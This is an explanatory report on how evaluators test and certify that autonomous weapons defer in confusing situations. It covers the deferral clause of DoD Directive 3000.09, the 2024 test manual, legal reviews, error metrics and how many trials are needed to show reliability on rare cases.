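# Testing and certifying that an autonomous weapon defers in the right situations

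## What deferring means and which errors a test must count

An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, can find and attack targets with no further human input. Some are drones that circle over an area until a target appears; others are guns or missiles with their own sensors and software. Because nobody approves each shot, the weapon's safety depends partly on whether it defers in situations it should not settle alone. A weapon defers when it holds fire, ends an attack it has begun, or asks an operator what to do. Machine-learning researchers call the same act abstention and study it in ordinary software, such as a program that reads medical scans and passes the doubtful ones to a doctor.

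Before a military fields an autonomous weapon, evaluators have to test whether it defers when it should, and an official has to certify that their evidence is good enough. Someone must first define what counts as deferring and what counts as an error.

### Who selects the target

Many discussions borrow their categories from the US Department of Defense's policy on these weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which classifies them by who or what selects the target. An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats the Israeli Harpy drone as arguably autonomous in this sense. Since the early 1990s, the Harpy has been able to detect enemy radars by their transmissions and destroy them, and the person who launches it does not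 pick the particular radar.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The usual example is the fire-and-forget missile: a pilot picks out an aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, also uses this example. A group of targets has to be a particular one, such as a certain formation of tanks. A weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, even though a human chose the model.

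An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop before it does unacceptable damage. A familiar example is a warship's close-in defensive gun, which in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles faster than the crew could approve each shot, while a sailor stands by to shut it off. Many writers call semi-autonomous weapons "human in the loop", supervised autonomous weapons "on the loop" and unsupervised ones "out of the loop".

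The same machine can belong to different categories depending on how it is used. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But an operator must approve each engagement, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice. A tester therefore has to know the mode of use as well as the hardware, because a human who approves every target may catch a mistake, and without that human the weapon's own deferral may be the last safeguard.

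Governments took much longer to agree on wording. In September 2026, a group of government experts working under the UN treaty on certain conventional weapons adopted by consensus a report that includes a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons, according to its chair's remarks to delegates, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's June draft, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), referred to systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator, which is close to the American formula. The American text may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to update the directive, though the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

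### What the weapon does once it has deferred

A drone in flight cannot simply stop. Every form of deferral needs a fallback action, meaning whatever the weapon physically does next.

Holding fire is simplest for a ship's gun, which just doesn't shoot, although the incoming object keeps approaching. A drone holds fire by circling while its fuel lasts, and designers must choose what it does when fuel runs low. It might fly home, or disarm its warhead and come down in an empty field. Ending an engagement is harder because the attack is already under way. A missile two seconds from impact may have no room left to turn, so testers need to know the last moment at which breaking off still works.

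A weapon needs a radio link and time to ask an operator. It also needs one behavior for the wait and another in case no answer arrives. The Congressional Research Service gives operations where communications are poor or absent as the main use for fully autonomous weapons, so a weapon that can defer only by asking may be unable to defer in the places where commanders have most reason to send it.

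A test of deferral has to continue until the fallback action is complete. A drone that rightly breaks off its attack on a suspected ambulance but then crashes into a market, still armed, has not behaved safely. A weapon that doesn't fire also hasn't necessarily deferred. If a drone flies past a parked bus, its software may have recognized the bus, failed to classify it and held fire, or never detected it. All three cases look the same from the ground, so testers need the weapon's internal records to tell them apart.

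### Four kinds of confusing case

A confusing case is an encounter in which the weapon should defer, regardless of its software's assessment of the target. The definition doesn't depend on that assessment because software can assign high confidence to a wrong assessment.

Some encounters are ambiguous. For example, a soldier climbs out of a trench with one arm raised and the other hand hidden by a wall, while two comrades alongside are still shooting. The soldier may be surrendering, in which case the law of war forbids an attack, or may be about to throw a grenade. More training data would not help much, since the visible evidence fits both readings.

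Others are novel. Suppose engineers trained a weapon's image classifier on tanks, trucks and cars, and a farmer comes down the road in a grain harvester with steel plates welded over the cab against shrapnel. The harvester is an out-of-distribution input, because the training data held nothing like it. Many classifiers assign every image to one of a fixed list of categories, with scores that add up to one. Such a classifier may label the harvester a tank with a high score, and a weapon that defers only when the score is low would then fail to defer.

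An enemy can also cause the confusion on purpose. For example, a crew could tow a cheap transmitter into a schoolyard, set it to imitate an air-defense radar and drive away. A radar-hunting drone would then receive the kind of signal it was built to attack, and the better the decoy, the more closely that signal would match a real radar's. The Department of Defense lists decoys, jamming, spoofing (sending false signals) and unanticipated battlefield situations as possible causes of failure in such weapons.

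Some encounters are clear when they begin but change while the weapon is on its way. Suppose a missile is flying toward an ammunition truck on an empty road when a family on foot comes round the bend. The right action changes at that moment from engaging to deferring, so the tester has to label each moment rather than the whole scene. Something similar happens if wind carries a drone out of its operating envelope, which is the set of places, times, targets and conditions for which officials have approved it. Just Security describes a less obvious change. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one.

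The kinds overlap in practice (a decoy may also be unlike anything in the training data), but they need different tests. Engineers can collect more pictures of odd farm machinery in advance, but not pictures of a decoy that an opponent has yet to invent.

### Who decides that a scene is confusing

Evaluators need an answer key to score a weapon, so someone must mark each test scene beforehand as confusing or clear. Experts will not always agree. In the case of the scattered tanks, one reviewer may argue that they are still enemy tanks inside the area the commander chose, so the swarm should carry on. Another may answer that the operator selected a formation that no longer exists, and that no human has judged these particular vehicles. Both reviewers know all the facts, but they disagree about how much the original human decision covers.

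For a decision about fielding the weapon, the attack on the decoy transmitter in the schoolyard should count as an error, even if no sensor on the drone could have exposed the fake. A strike on the school is an unintended engagement, which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. Engineers also have reason to record separately whether the sensors had picked up anything that better software could have used.

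A weapon's measured failure rate can depend heavily on how reviewers label the test scenes. Suppose a weapon engages in 20 of the 100 scenes that one panel marked as confusing, and a second panel considers 15 of those 20 clear but agrees with the other labels. The failure rate drops from 20% to 5 in 85, or about 6%, even though the weapon's behavior is the same. A sensible precaution is to have several reviewers label the scenes independently before the trial, because a reviewer who has just watched the weapon fire can easily find reasons to call the scene clear, and to publish the results both with and without the disputed scenes.

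### Why overall accuracy misleads

Once the labels are fixed, a weapon can err by engaging in a confusing case (a missed deferral) or by deferring in a case it should have handled itself (a needless deferral). A missed deferral can kill people whom nobody meant to attack. A needless deferral can also kill people, if the object that the ship's gun let through was a real missile. The Department of Defense explicitly rules out reducing risk by "never engaging targets".

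Machine-learning researchers also measure coverage, the share of encounters in which the system acts without deferring, and selective risk, the error rate among those encounters.

Suppose the weapon that failed in 20 of 100 confusing scenes, by the first panel's labels, goes through 10,000 encounters. Of these, 100 are confusing and 9,900 are clear, and the right action in every clear one is to engage. The weapon defers in 80 of the confusing encounters and 495 of the clear ones. If it makes no other mistakes, it acts correctly in 80 + 9,405 = 9,485 encounters. The table compares it with a weapon that never defers and one that always does.

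| | Weapon in the example | Never defers | Always defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, all encounters | 94.85% | 99% | 1% |
| Missed deferrals, of 100 confusing cases | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Needless deferrals, of 9,900 clear cases | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Coverage | 94.25% | 100% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 0.21% | 1% | undefined |

By overall accuracy the best of the three is the weapon with no ability to defer at all, which attacks in every one of the 100 cases where it should not. The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *p* be the share of encounters that are confusing, *m* the rate of missed deferrals among them and *n* the rate of needless deferrals among the clear ones. Then

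accuracy = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *n*).

With *p* at 1%, a one-point rise in *n* lowers accuracy 99 times as much as a one-point rise in *m*. The weapon in the example would be more accurate than the weapon that never defers only if it made fewer needless deferrals than warranted ones, that is, fewer than 80 in 9,900 clear encounters, or about 0.8%. An engineer who tunes the software for accuracy alone will therefore tend to eliminate deferrals.

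The share of deferrals that were warranted misleads in another direction, by making the detector look broken. It is 80 out of 575, or 14%, so an operator who had to answer every deferral would find about six in seven pointless. This low share mostly reflects how common clear cases are. On an enriched test, which evaluators deliberately load with confusing cases, the same weapon might face 5,000 confusing cases and 5,000 clear ones. It would then defer rightly 4,000 times and needlessly 250 times, so 94% of its deferrals would be warranted. Its accuracy would fall to 87.5%, and that of the weapon that never defers would fall to 50%. Only the two error rates, 20% and 5%, are unchanged. They carry over to a representative test, whose cases occur in the proportions expected in use, as long as the confusing cases in both tests are similarly difficult.

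Selective risk is a better measure than accuracy here because it ranks the weapon that defers above the one that never does. But a designer can often lower selective risk by making the weapon defer more, so it should be read alongside coverage. Like accuracy, it also changes with the mix of cases. Overall accuracy cannot measure deferral. A test has to report the rate of missed deferrals and the rate of needless ones, each with the counts used to calculate it.

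Even the missed-deferral rate is an average over different kinds of confusing case. If a test had 70 ambiguous scenes, ten novel ones, ten decoys and ten late changes, a weapon could attack every decoy, ignore every late change and still score 80 out of 100 by deferring in all the others. An enemy who learned of that weakness would use more decoys, which is a good reason to report the rate separately for each kind of case.

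### Where these counts come from

Evaluators gather such figures at several stages of a weapon's development. Verification checks whether the system meets its written requirements, for instance that a drone turns back after 30 seconds without a radio link. Validation checks whether the system serves its intended use, which it may not do if the 30-second rule is a poor one. Developmental testing checks the system against its specification, usually while engineers are still changing the design. Operational testing has typical users operate the system in realistic conditions.

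Reliability and robustness come up at every stage. The White House defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. When an autonomous weapon is outside those conditions, performing well may mean not firing.

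## What the rules require testers to show

Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the closest the directive comes to a duty to defer. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other relevant limits that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The directive binds the department's staff but is not a statute, so the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it without a vote in Congress.

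### What the deferral clause covers

Suppose a brigade sends a drone to look for artillery in a 20-by-20-kilometer area for 40 minutes, because the commander expects no friendly troops there during that time. The drone finds a howitzer in minute 39 and needs three more minutes to reach it. Under the clause, it must drop the attack or get an operator's permission to continue. The same applies if the howitzer leaves the area. The "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" might include cloud that blocks the camera's view, or an order to attack only stationary vehicles. The directive doesn't list these constraints, so each program has to write down its own, and a tester can check only those.

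Limits of this kind suit testing well because engineers can state them as numbers, fly the drone to the edge of its permitted area or give it a short time limit, and see whether it breaks off. But the drone relies on its software's estimates of time and position. If it navigates by satellite and an enemy transmits false signals, it may cross the boundary while its software still places it well inside. A good test therefore includes false position signals and compares the drone's log with an independent track.

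The clause applies only once an engagement has begun, so it does not cover holding fire beforehand. It also does not cover the fallback action. The directive's general requirements on system safety govern what a drone does with its warhead after breaking off.

### Whether it reaches a weapon that is confidently wrong

Suppose that in minute ten the drone finds a farmer's armored harvester in the middle of the box, classifies it as a self-propelled howitzer with 98% confidence, and destroys it. On a narrow reading, the clause was never triggered, because its limits concern when, where and in what conditions the weapon attacks, and the drone stayed within all of them.

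The narrow reading is probably the better one, though a broader reading is possible. The engagement has to be consistent with what the commander intended, and no commander intended to destroy a harvester, so one could argue that the drone was unable to complete the engagement as intended and had to stop. The clause does not mention the weapon's own confidence, which supports this argument. But the intentions in that sentence apply to the time frame, the area and the other constraints, and the target's identity is not on the list. The broad reading also leaves engineers with nothing to build, because a drone can stop when its time runs out but has no comparable signal that a confident classification is false.

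The directive still covers confident errors through the requirements before and after the deferral clause. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon functions as anticipated against adaptive adversaries using realistic countermeasures, and that it is robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by decoys and unanticipated situations. The table matches each kind of confusing case to the wording that fits it best.

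| Confusing case | Closest requirement in the 2023 directive | Must the weapon itself defer? |
|---|---|---|
| Time runs out, or the target leaves the area | Deferral clause | Yes |
| A family walks toward the target during the attack | Deferral clause, if the program wrote a constraint for this; otherwise the design must account for risks to non-targets | Only with such a constraint |
| A soldier may be surrendering | General duty to minimize failures | Not specified |
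| An object unlike the training data | Same duty, which covers unanticipated situations | Not specified |
| An enemy decoy | Function as anticipated against countermeasures | Not specified |

The department requires a drone to defer whenever it runs out of time, but it requires only that errors such as mistaking a harvester for a howitzer be rare enough. The program can meet the second requirement by adding a deferral mechanism, improving the classifier, or sending the drone only where there are no farms.

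### "Sufficient confidence" without a number

The directive gives no figure for how rare errors must be. A complete standard would need two figures, as in "95% confidence that the weapon attacks in no more than one in 100 confusing cases of a stated kind". The one in 100 is the error rate that officials will accept, and the 95% is the strength of the evidence that the true rate is no higher. The Department of Defense instead uses the phrases "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements for the error rate and "sufficient confidence" for the strength of the evidence.

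The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering is to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy in weapon systems". This duty appears in a paragraph on research priorities, next to the development of new test methods, which suggests that the drafters thought the thresholds still had to be worked out. The same official oversees metrics for developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office the Pentagon cut sharply in 2025, oversees the standards for operational testing.

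A single pass mark would probably not suit every weapon, because a ship's gun that wrongly holds fire may lead to the crew's deaths, while a radar-hunting drone that wrongly attacks may destroy a school. The directive instead requires test plans to reach a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". However, it does not require a program to fix the acceptable error rate and the level of confidence before the first trial, so a program can choose its pass mark after seeing its results. A careful evaluator would insist on fixing both beforehand.

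The glossary rules out cutting risk by never engaging. It requires unintended engagements to fall to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", so a program can't make the weapon so cautious that it hardly fires and then present the low number of wrongful attacks as success. For a tester, this implies a limit on needless deferrals as well as on missed ones, but the directive sets neither limit.

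### What Section 3 adds on testing

Section 3 of the directive, on testing, applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however a program buys them, so rushed prototypes are not exempt. It calls for rigorous verification and validation, realistic developmental and operational testing, and analysis of emergent behavior, which nobody designed and which arises when parts of a system interact. Testers must repeat their cybersecurity tests as the system develops.

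For weapons with AI, testers must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If the design requirements for a drone omit unfamiliar vehicles, the drone can pass without being tested on one. The directive refers to the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway for the meaning of "robust AI". *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found 29 of the 64 efforts in that plan incomplete as of April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorized posts in February. The unfinished plan doesn't prove that any weapon is unsafe, but it makes the test standard hard to apply.

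Testers must also check that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy on new input data. This matters for deferral because an enemy may use a decoy that nobody foresaw. A unit could then record the decoy, and engineers could retrain the software overnight to ignore it. But retraining can also change how the software responds to everything else, and the directive requires further testing of changes made after a weapon's initial operational test.

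Retesting relies on a description of the weapon as a set of operating states, such as searching, tracking, attacking and waiting for an operator. A "state transition matrix" records how the weapon can move from one state to another. The weapon defers when it moves from tracking or attacking to waiting or flying home. If the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs it, testers must test a new state separately, and a change to the matrix may mean retesting the whole weapon.

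This works well for software that engineers write as explicit rules, but less well for a retrained image classifier. After retraining, the drone may switch from attacking to waiting half as often, even though the list of permitted moves is unchanged. Section 3 also has a broader rule that updates must not degrade "critical safety features", but testers could use that rule to catch the change only if the program had classed deferral as such a feature and measured its rate before the update.

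### Two reviews and the weapons that skip them

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. A working group of lawyers, testers and military staff supports these officials.

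At the earlier review, the officials must verify that the design meets the deferral clause, which the checklist repeats almost word for word. They also verify that test plans exist and that the weapon's logic for choosing targets, together with how commanders plan to use the weapon, accounts for risks to non-targets.

The checklist for fielding requires tests that have assessed the weapon's performance and reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and have shown that engineers can correct unintended behavior quickly. It also requires a monitoring regime, training and a legal review. It has no separate item on deferral, although the general policy still requires testing to give sufficient confidence in deferral, and a diligent reviewer would ask about it. The checklists require officials to check deferral as a feature of the design, before most of the evidence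 exists, but no later item requires them to look at a measured rate of missed deferrals.

A weapon keeps its approval until its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", so if engineers retrain the software every few weeks, those running the program have to decide each time whether the approval still covers the weapon.

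Some weapons never go to the three officials at all. The exemptions cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as they target objects and not people
- similar weapons that defend drones and remotely piloted vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers

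These weapons are exempt from the senior review, but they still have to meet the deferral clause and go through the tests in Section 3. Defensive guns are exempt because a supervisor can step in, yet the exemption applies to attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for unhurried decisions. An operator with four seconds to judge a radar track may add little to the software's judgment. If the weapon fails to defer in that situation, it could shoot down a friendly aircraft, so a tester should not read the exemption as a sign that deferral matters less.

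In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials involved may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The waiver covers the senior approvals and their checklists but not the deferral clause or Section 3, so a weapon fielded under a waiver should still have been tested, although the three officials would no longer have to confirm it. The defense act for fiscal 2026 has a section on notifying Congress of such waivers, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

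Outsiders can see little of how officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Without published cases, outsiders cannot tell what level of evidence officials have accepted as "sufficient".

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

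The deferral rule in the original text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), covered only time. A weapon had to finish an engagement in a time frame consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or seek an operator's input. An amendment in May 2017, which the Department of Defense described as administrative, did not change the clause. The 2023 version added the geographic area and the other constraints.

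The 2023 rules also require the weapon to "obtain" operator input before continuing, whereas the 2012 rules required it only to "seek" input. Read literally, the older wording allowed a weapon to continue its attack if it asked for input and got no reply, which the newer wording rules out. Evaluators can test this directly by letting the weapon ask and making sure that nobody answers.

The 2023 text, however, sets a weaker standard of evidence. The 2012 text required that testing and training "ensure" the listed behavior, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence" in it. No finite series of tests can ensure how a complicated machine will behave in a war, so the later wording is more realistic. It is also easier to satisfy, since an official can be confident on thin evidence. The sentence about never engaging targets is also new.

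The 2012 directive also contained a rule on lost communications, which the 2023 version dropped. If the radio link to a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform failed or degraded, the weapon was not allowed to select and engage targets that an authorized person had not already chosen. The 2023 version mentions degraded communications only in its list of possible causes of failure.

The practical loss may be small, because a drone designed to pick its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and so is not exempt from senior review. But the old sentence was unusually concrete. A tester could jam the link in mid-flight, and a drone that then attacked a new target had plainly broken the rule. A tester today would have to derive the same requirement from the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and the general duty to minimize failures.

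The 2023 directive also changed the waiver paragraph, dropping the 2012 rule that the legal review could not be waived. The change may have been only editorial, because a separate section that the waiver does not cover still requires legal reviews.

The wider clause and the change from "seek" to "obtain" added to the requirements on deferral, although officials played down the revision at the time. One told the Department of Defense's news service that it was "a clarification, not a major change". Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense took a similar view, and thought that the new flowchart and working group had turned a vague review into a procedure that program managers could follow. Their view seems right for the review process.

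### The test manual of 2024

In December 2024 the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued DoD Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It contains much of the procedure that the directive lacks.

Its most useful rule is that testers must keep one dataset, the independent test set, hidden from developers. Developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers to measure the finished model. The independent test set must have no item in common with these three. If engineers know that the test set contains 40 pictures of harvesters, they can train the software to defer on harvesters, and testers then learn nothing from a perfect score about what it would do with a fire engine.

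The independent set must be operationally representative, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and contain out-of-distribution samples. These requirements conflict. If odd objects turn up in one encounter out of 500, a representative set of 5,000 images contains ten of them, too few to measure a deferral rate precisely. A set with hundreds of odd objects no longer reflects how often they appear in real use. Testers can solve this by scoring a representative part and an enriched part separately, but the manual has no instruction to do so.

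It also does not name a measure of deferral. It requires test plans to include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall", plus others that suit the system. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. An evaluator can use these to measure deferral by treating "this case is confusing" as the positive answer. Recall is then one minus the rate of missed deferrals, and precision is the share of deferrals that were warranted. But an evaluator who makes the more obvious choice of "this is a tank" as the positive answer may report good figures for target recognition without measuring deferral.

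The manual has firmer requirements for testing against enemy action. Live fire testing, which examines whether a system survives attack and destroys what it should, must cover attacks on the AI itself, including evasion and data poisoning. In evasion, an opponent manipulates what the system perceives so that it gets the wrong answer, for example by using a decoy. In data poisoning, the opponent corrupts the data used to train or test the model. The manual permits testers to examine the AI model on its own but requires them to test it as part of the whole system. That is a sensible priority, because a classifier's uncertainty estimate is useless if the flight software doesn't act on it.

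The planning rules in the manual's second half come closest to addressing confusing cases. Test plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected parameters and quantified bounds. Oddly, they must do so by choosing test cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)". A cautious evaluator would also test outside the envelope, since a weapon that behaves well up to the edge may behave badly just beyond it. Plans must also include simulation for rare and dangerous conditions, and state when engineers retrain the model and what testing follows.

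During and after the trials, testers have to gather evidence across the full range of operating conditions, document unexpected outcomes and make it possible to detect drift in the incoming data. They must also support monitoring of the fielded system, for example through automatic alerts, disengagement, and a return to earlier software or "safer modes" if performance goes wrong. The manual treats disengagement and safer modes, which resemble deferral, as safeguards for a system that has already begun to perform badly, and it sets no pass mark for how often they must work. Testers also have to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's behavior when it leaves its expected envelope, which matters whenever the weapon defers by referring a decision to a person.

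The manual's largest gap is in its scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to maximize a reward, and a designer might use it to teach a drone when to continue an attack and when to break it off. The manual would cover the image classifier that labels the vehicle but not the component that makes that decision. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to that component, because it applies whatever technique the engineers used. Testers would therefore have to establish sufficient confidence in the component without an official procedure.

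### The position in December 2026

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 allowed 90 days for updating the directive. That period ended on September 3, apparently without a public revision, so it is unknown whether the deferral clause will remain. The department must now also review the directive every year.

The White House memorandum gives some hints about the direction a revised directive might take. It criticizes bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI and calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also demands that AI systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Because that definition describes people stopping a machine, a revised directive could meet it in full without addressing whether a machine can stop by itself, which is the only way it can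 stop once the radio link is gone.

The memorandum also ordered standardized methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security within 120 days, by October 3. Officials were to submit them for review "prior to publication, where appropriate", so outsiders may never see some of them. Meanwhile, the White House wants the military to have the most advanced commercial models without delay. Many of these are generative models, which the 2024 manual does not cover.

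Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians if it compressed testing. DefenseScoop first reported the letter in *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Gallego also wrote that an enemy might try to cause an incident that kills civilians in an allied country, because the United States could then lose its bases or overflight rights there. Testers usually assume a decoy is meant to waste a missile or protect a real radar. An opponent who wants the drone to hit the school would build a different decoy and put it somewhere else.

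In an October report by Congress's auditors, officials described weapons and other AI projects that don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). According to Oliverio, the council meant to coordinate that work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

Congress may also set rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the Senate version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which includes provisions on testing and an incident repository. These would bind the Pentagon only if both chambers passed them in a final text and the president signed it. They would then be harder to remove than a directive, which a deputy secretary can replace by signing a new one.

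The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. A November 30 memo, described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets October 1, 2027 for initial operations, and the department is seeking powers for the command like those of a military service. The 2023 directive assigns the main design and testing duties to the services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. If the new command develops weapons itself, a revised directive will have to specify who tests them.

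### Legal reviews, Britain and the UN

Most countries' obligation to examine a new weapon comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops or acquires a weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a test method or error rate, and states don't have to publish their findings.

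A lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon needs much the same evidence as an engineer. The law forbids attacking soldiers who have surrendered, and it forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target. Whether a drone can comply depends partly on what it does when it can't tell a surrendering soldier from an armed one. If the tests never measured that, the lawyer can still approve the drone for a narrower use, such as attacking ships far from shipping lanes, where it is unlikely to have to make that distinction.

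Britain is a party to the protocol and carries out such reviews. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence also issued Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI. It covers AI throughout defense and puts the ministry's ethical principles into practice, including the principle that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The word "demonstrably", like "sufficient confidence" in the American text, puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the system but leaves open how much proof is enough.

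The UN talks on conventional weapons are more general. In 2019 the participating states endorsed guiding principles under which risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, testing and deployment of weapons that use emerging technologies. The principles are not binding and set no threshold. The experts' report of September 2026 brought governments closer to agreeing on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, but it is not a treaty, and each state still decides how many trials a weapon must pass.

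## How many trials it takes to prove reliability on rare cases

None of these rules specifies a number of trials, but statisticians can calculate one with a simple formula once officials choose the error rate they will accept and the confidence they want. Testing deferral takes a manageable number of trials if testers can stage confusing cases, but a very large number if they have to wait for such cases to occur.

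### The zero-failure rule

Suppose officials want evidence that a drone attacks in fewer than 1% of confusing cases, and it defers in all *n* such cases that testers give it. A drone that attacks in exactly 1% of them would defer in any single case with probability 0.99 and in all *n* cases with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 cases. Deferring in all 100 therefore proves little about whether the drone's true rate is below 1%.

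The test has to be long enough that such a drone would seldom pass. For a confidence level *C* and a maximum rate *p*, this means

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, or *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

At 95% confidence, the drone needs 299 trials without a failure to support a failure-rate limit of 1%, and 2,995 to support a limit of 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the limit, *p*, gives nearly the same answers, since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Car engineers apply this approximation to distances, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains how the standard ISO 21448 uses it as a stopping criterion for test drives.

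Here, "95% confidence" means that a drone with an error rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the drone's error rate is below 1%. The 95% level is a convention. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study of self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock, mentions that the automotive industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, 69 clean trials would be enough for the drone, while 99% confidence would require 459.

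A drone that fails once can still pass, but it needs a longer test. Testers have to run enough trials that a drone whose failure rate *p* is exactly at the limit would rarely finish with one failure or none. The chance of that in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. For a limit of 1%, the test takes 473 trials in total with one failure and 628 with two.

Testers have to choose between these plans before they start. If they plan 299 trials but extend the test to 473 after seeing one failure, a drone with a true failure rate of 1% can pass at either stage. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, so the test no longer provides the 95% confidence that the report may still state.

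The shortest plan can also reject good weapons. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials and so failing the test. If the plan allows one failure in 473 trials, that drone fails the test only about 8% of the time. A program manager who trusts the drone might reasonably pay for the extra 174 trials.

### Waiting for confusing cases to turn up

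All of these trials have to be confusing cases. If one encounter in 10,000 is confusing, a representative test needs about 3 million encounters to supply 299 of them. At ten encounters per flight hour, that is 299,000 hours, or four months of round-the-clock flying by 100 drones. Reviewers would also have to identify the confusing encounters from recordings, since the drone's own software can't be trusted to do it.

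| Highest acceptable rate of missed deferrals | Confusing cases needed, no failures | Confusing cases needed, one failure | Representative encounters for the no-failure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 590,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 2.99 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 29.95 million |

*95% confidence; one encounter in 10,000 is confusing.*

A shorter representative test can mislead readers who overlook which cases it contained. In 3,000 encounters, there is a 74% chance that none is confusing, in which case even a drone that cannot defer would finish with no missed deferrals. The same test would measure needless deferrals well, because almost all of the encounters would be clear. If the test contained no confusing cases, its report should make no claim about missed deferrals.

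### Loading the test with confusing cases

The obvious remedy is an enriched test, in which testers build 299 confusing scenes on a range or in a simulator and skip the millions of ordinary encounters in between. But the result holds only for the mix of confusing cases they thought of.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, set out the arithmetic for self-driving cars. If a car fails in a share θᵢ of the scenarios of kind *i*, and kind *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of what it meets on the road, its overall failure rate is the weighted sum

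θ = *w*₁θ₁ + *w*₂θ₂ + … + *wₖ*θₖ.

An enriched test can measure each θᵢ but supplies none of the weights, which have to come from records of real use.

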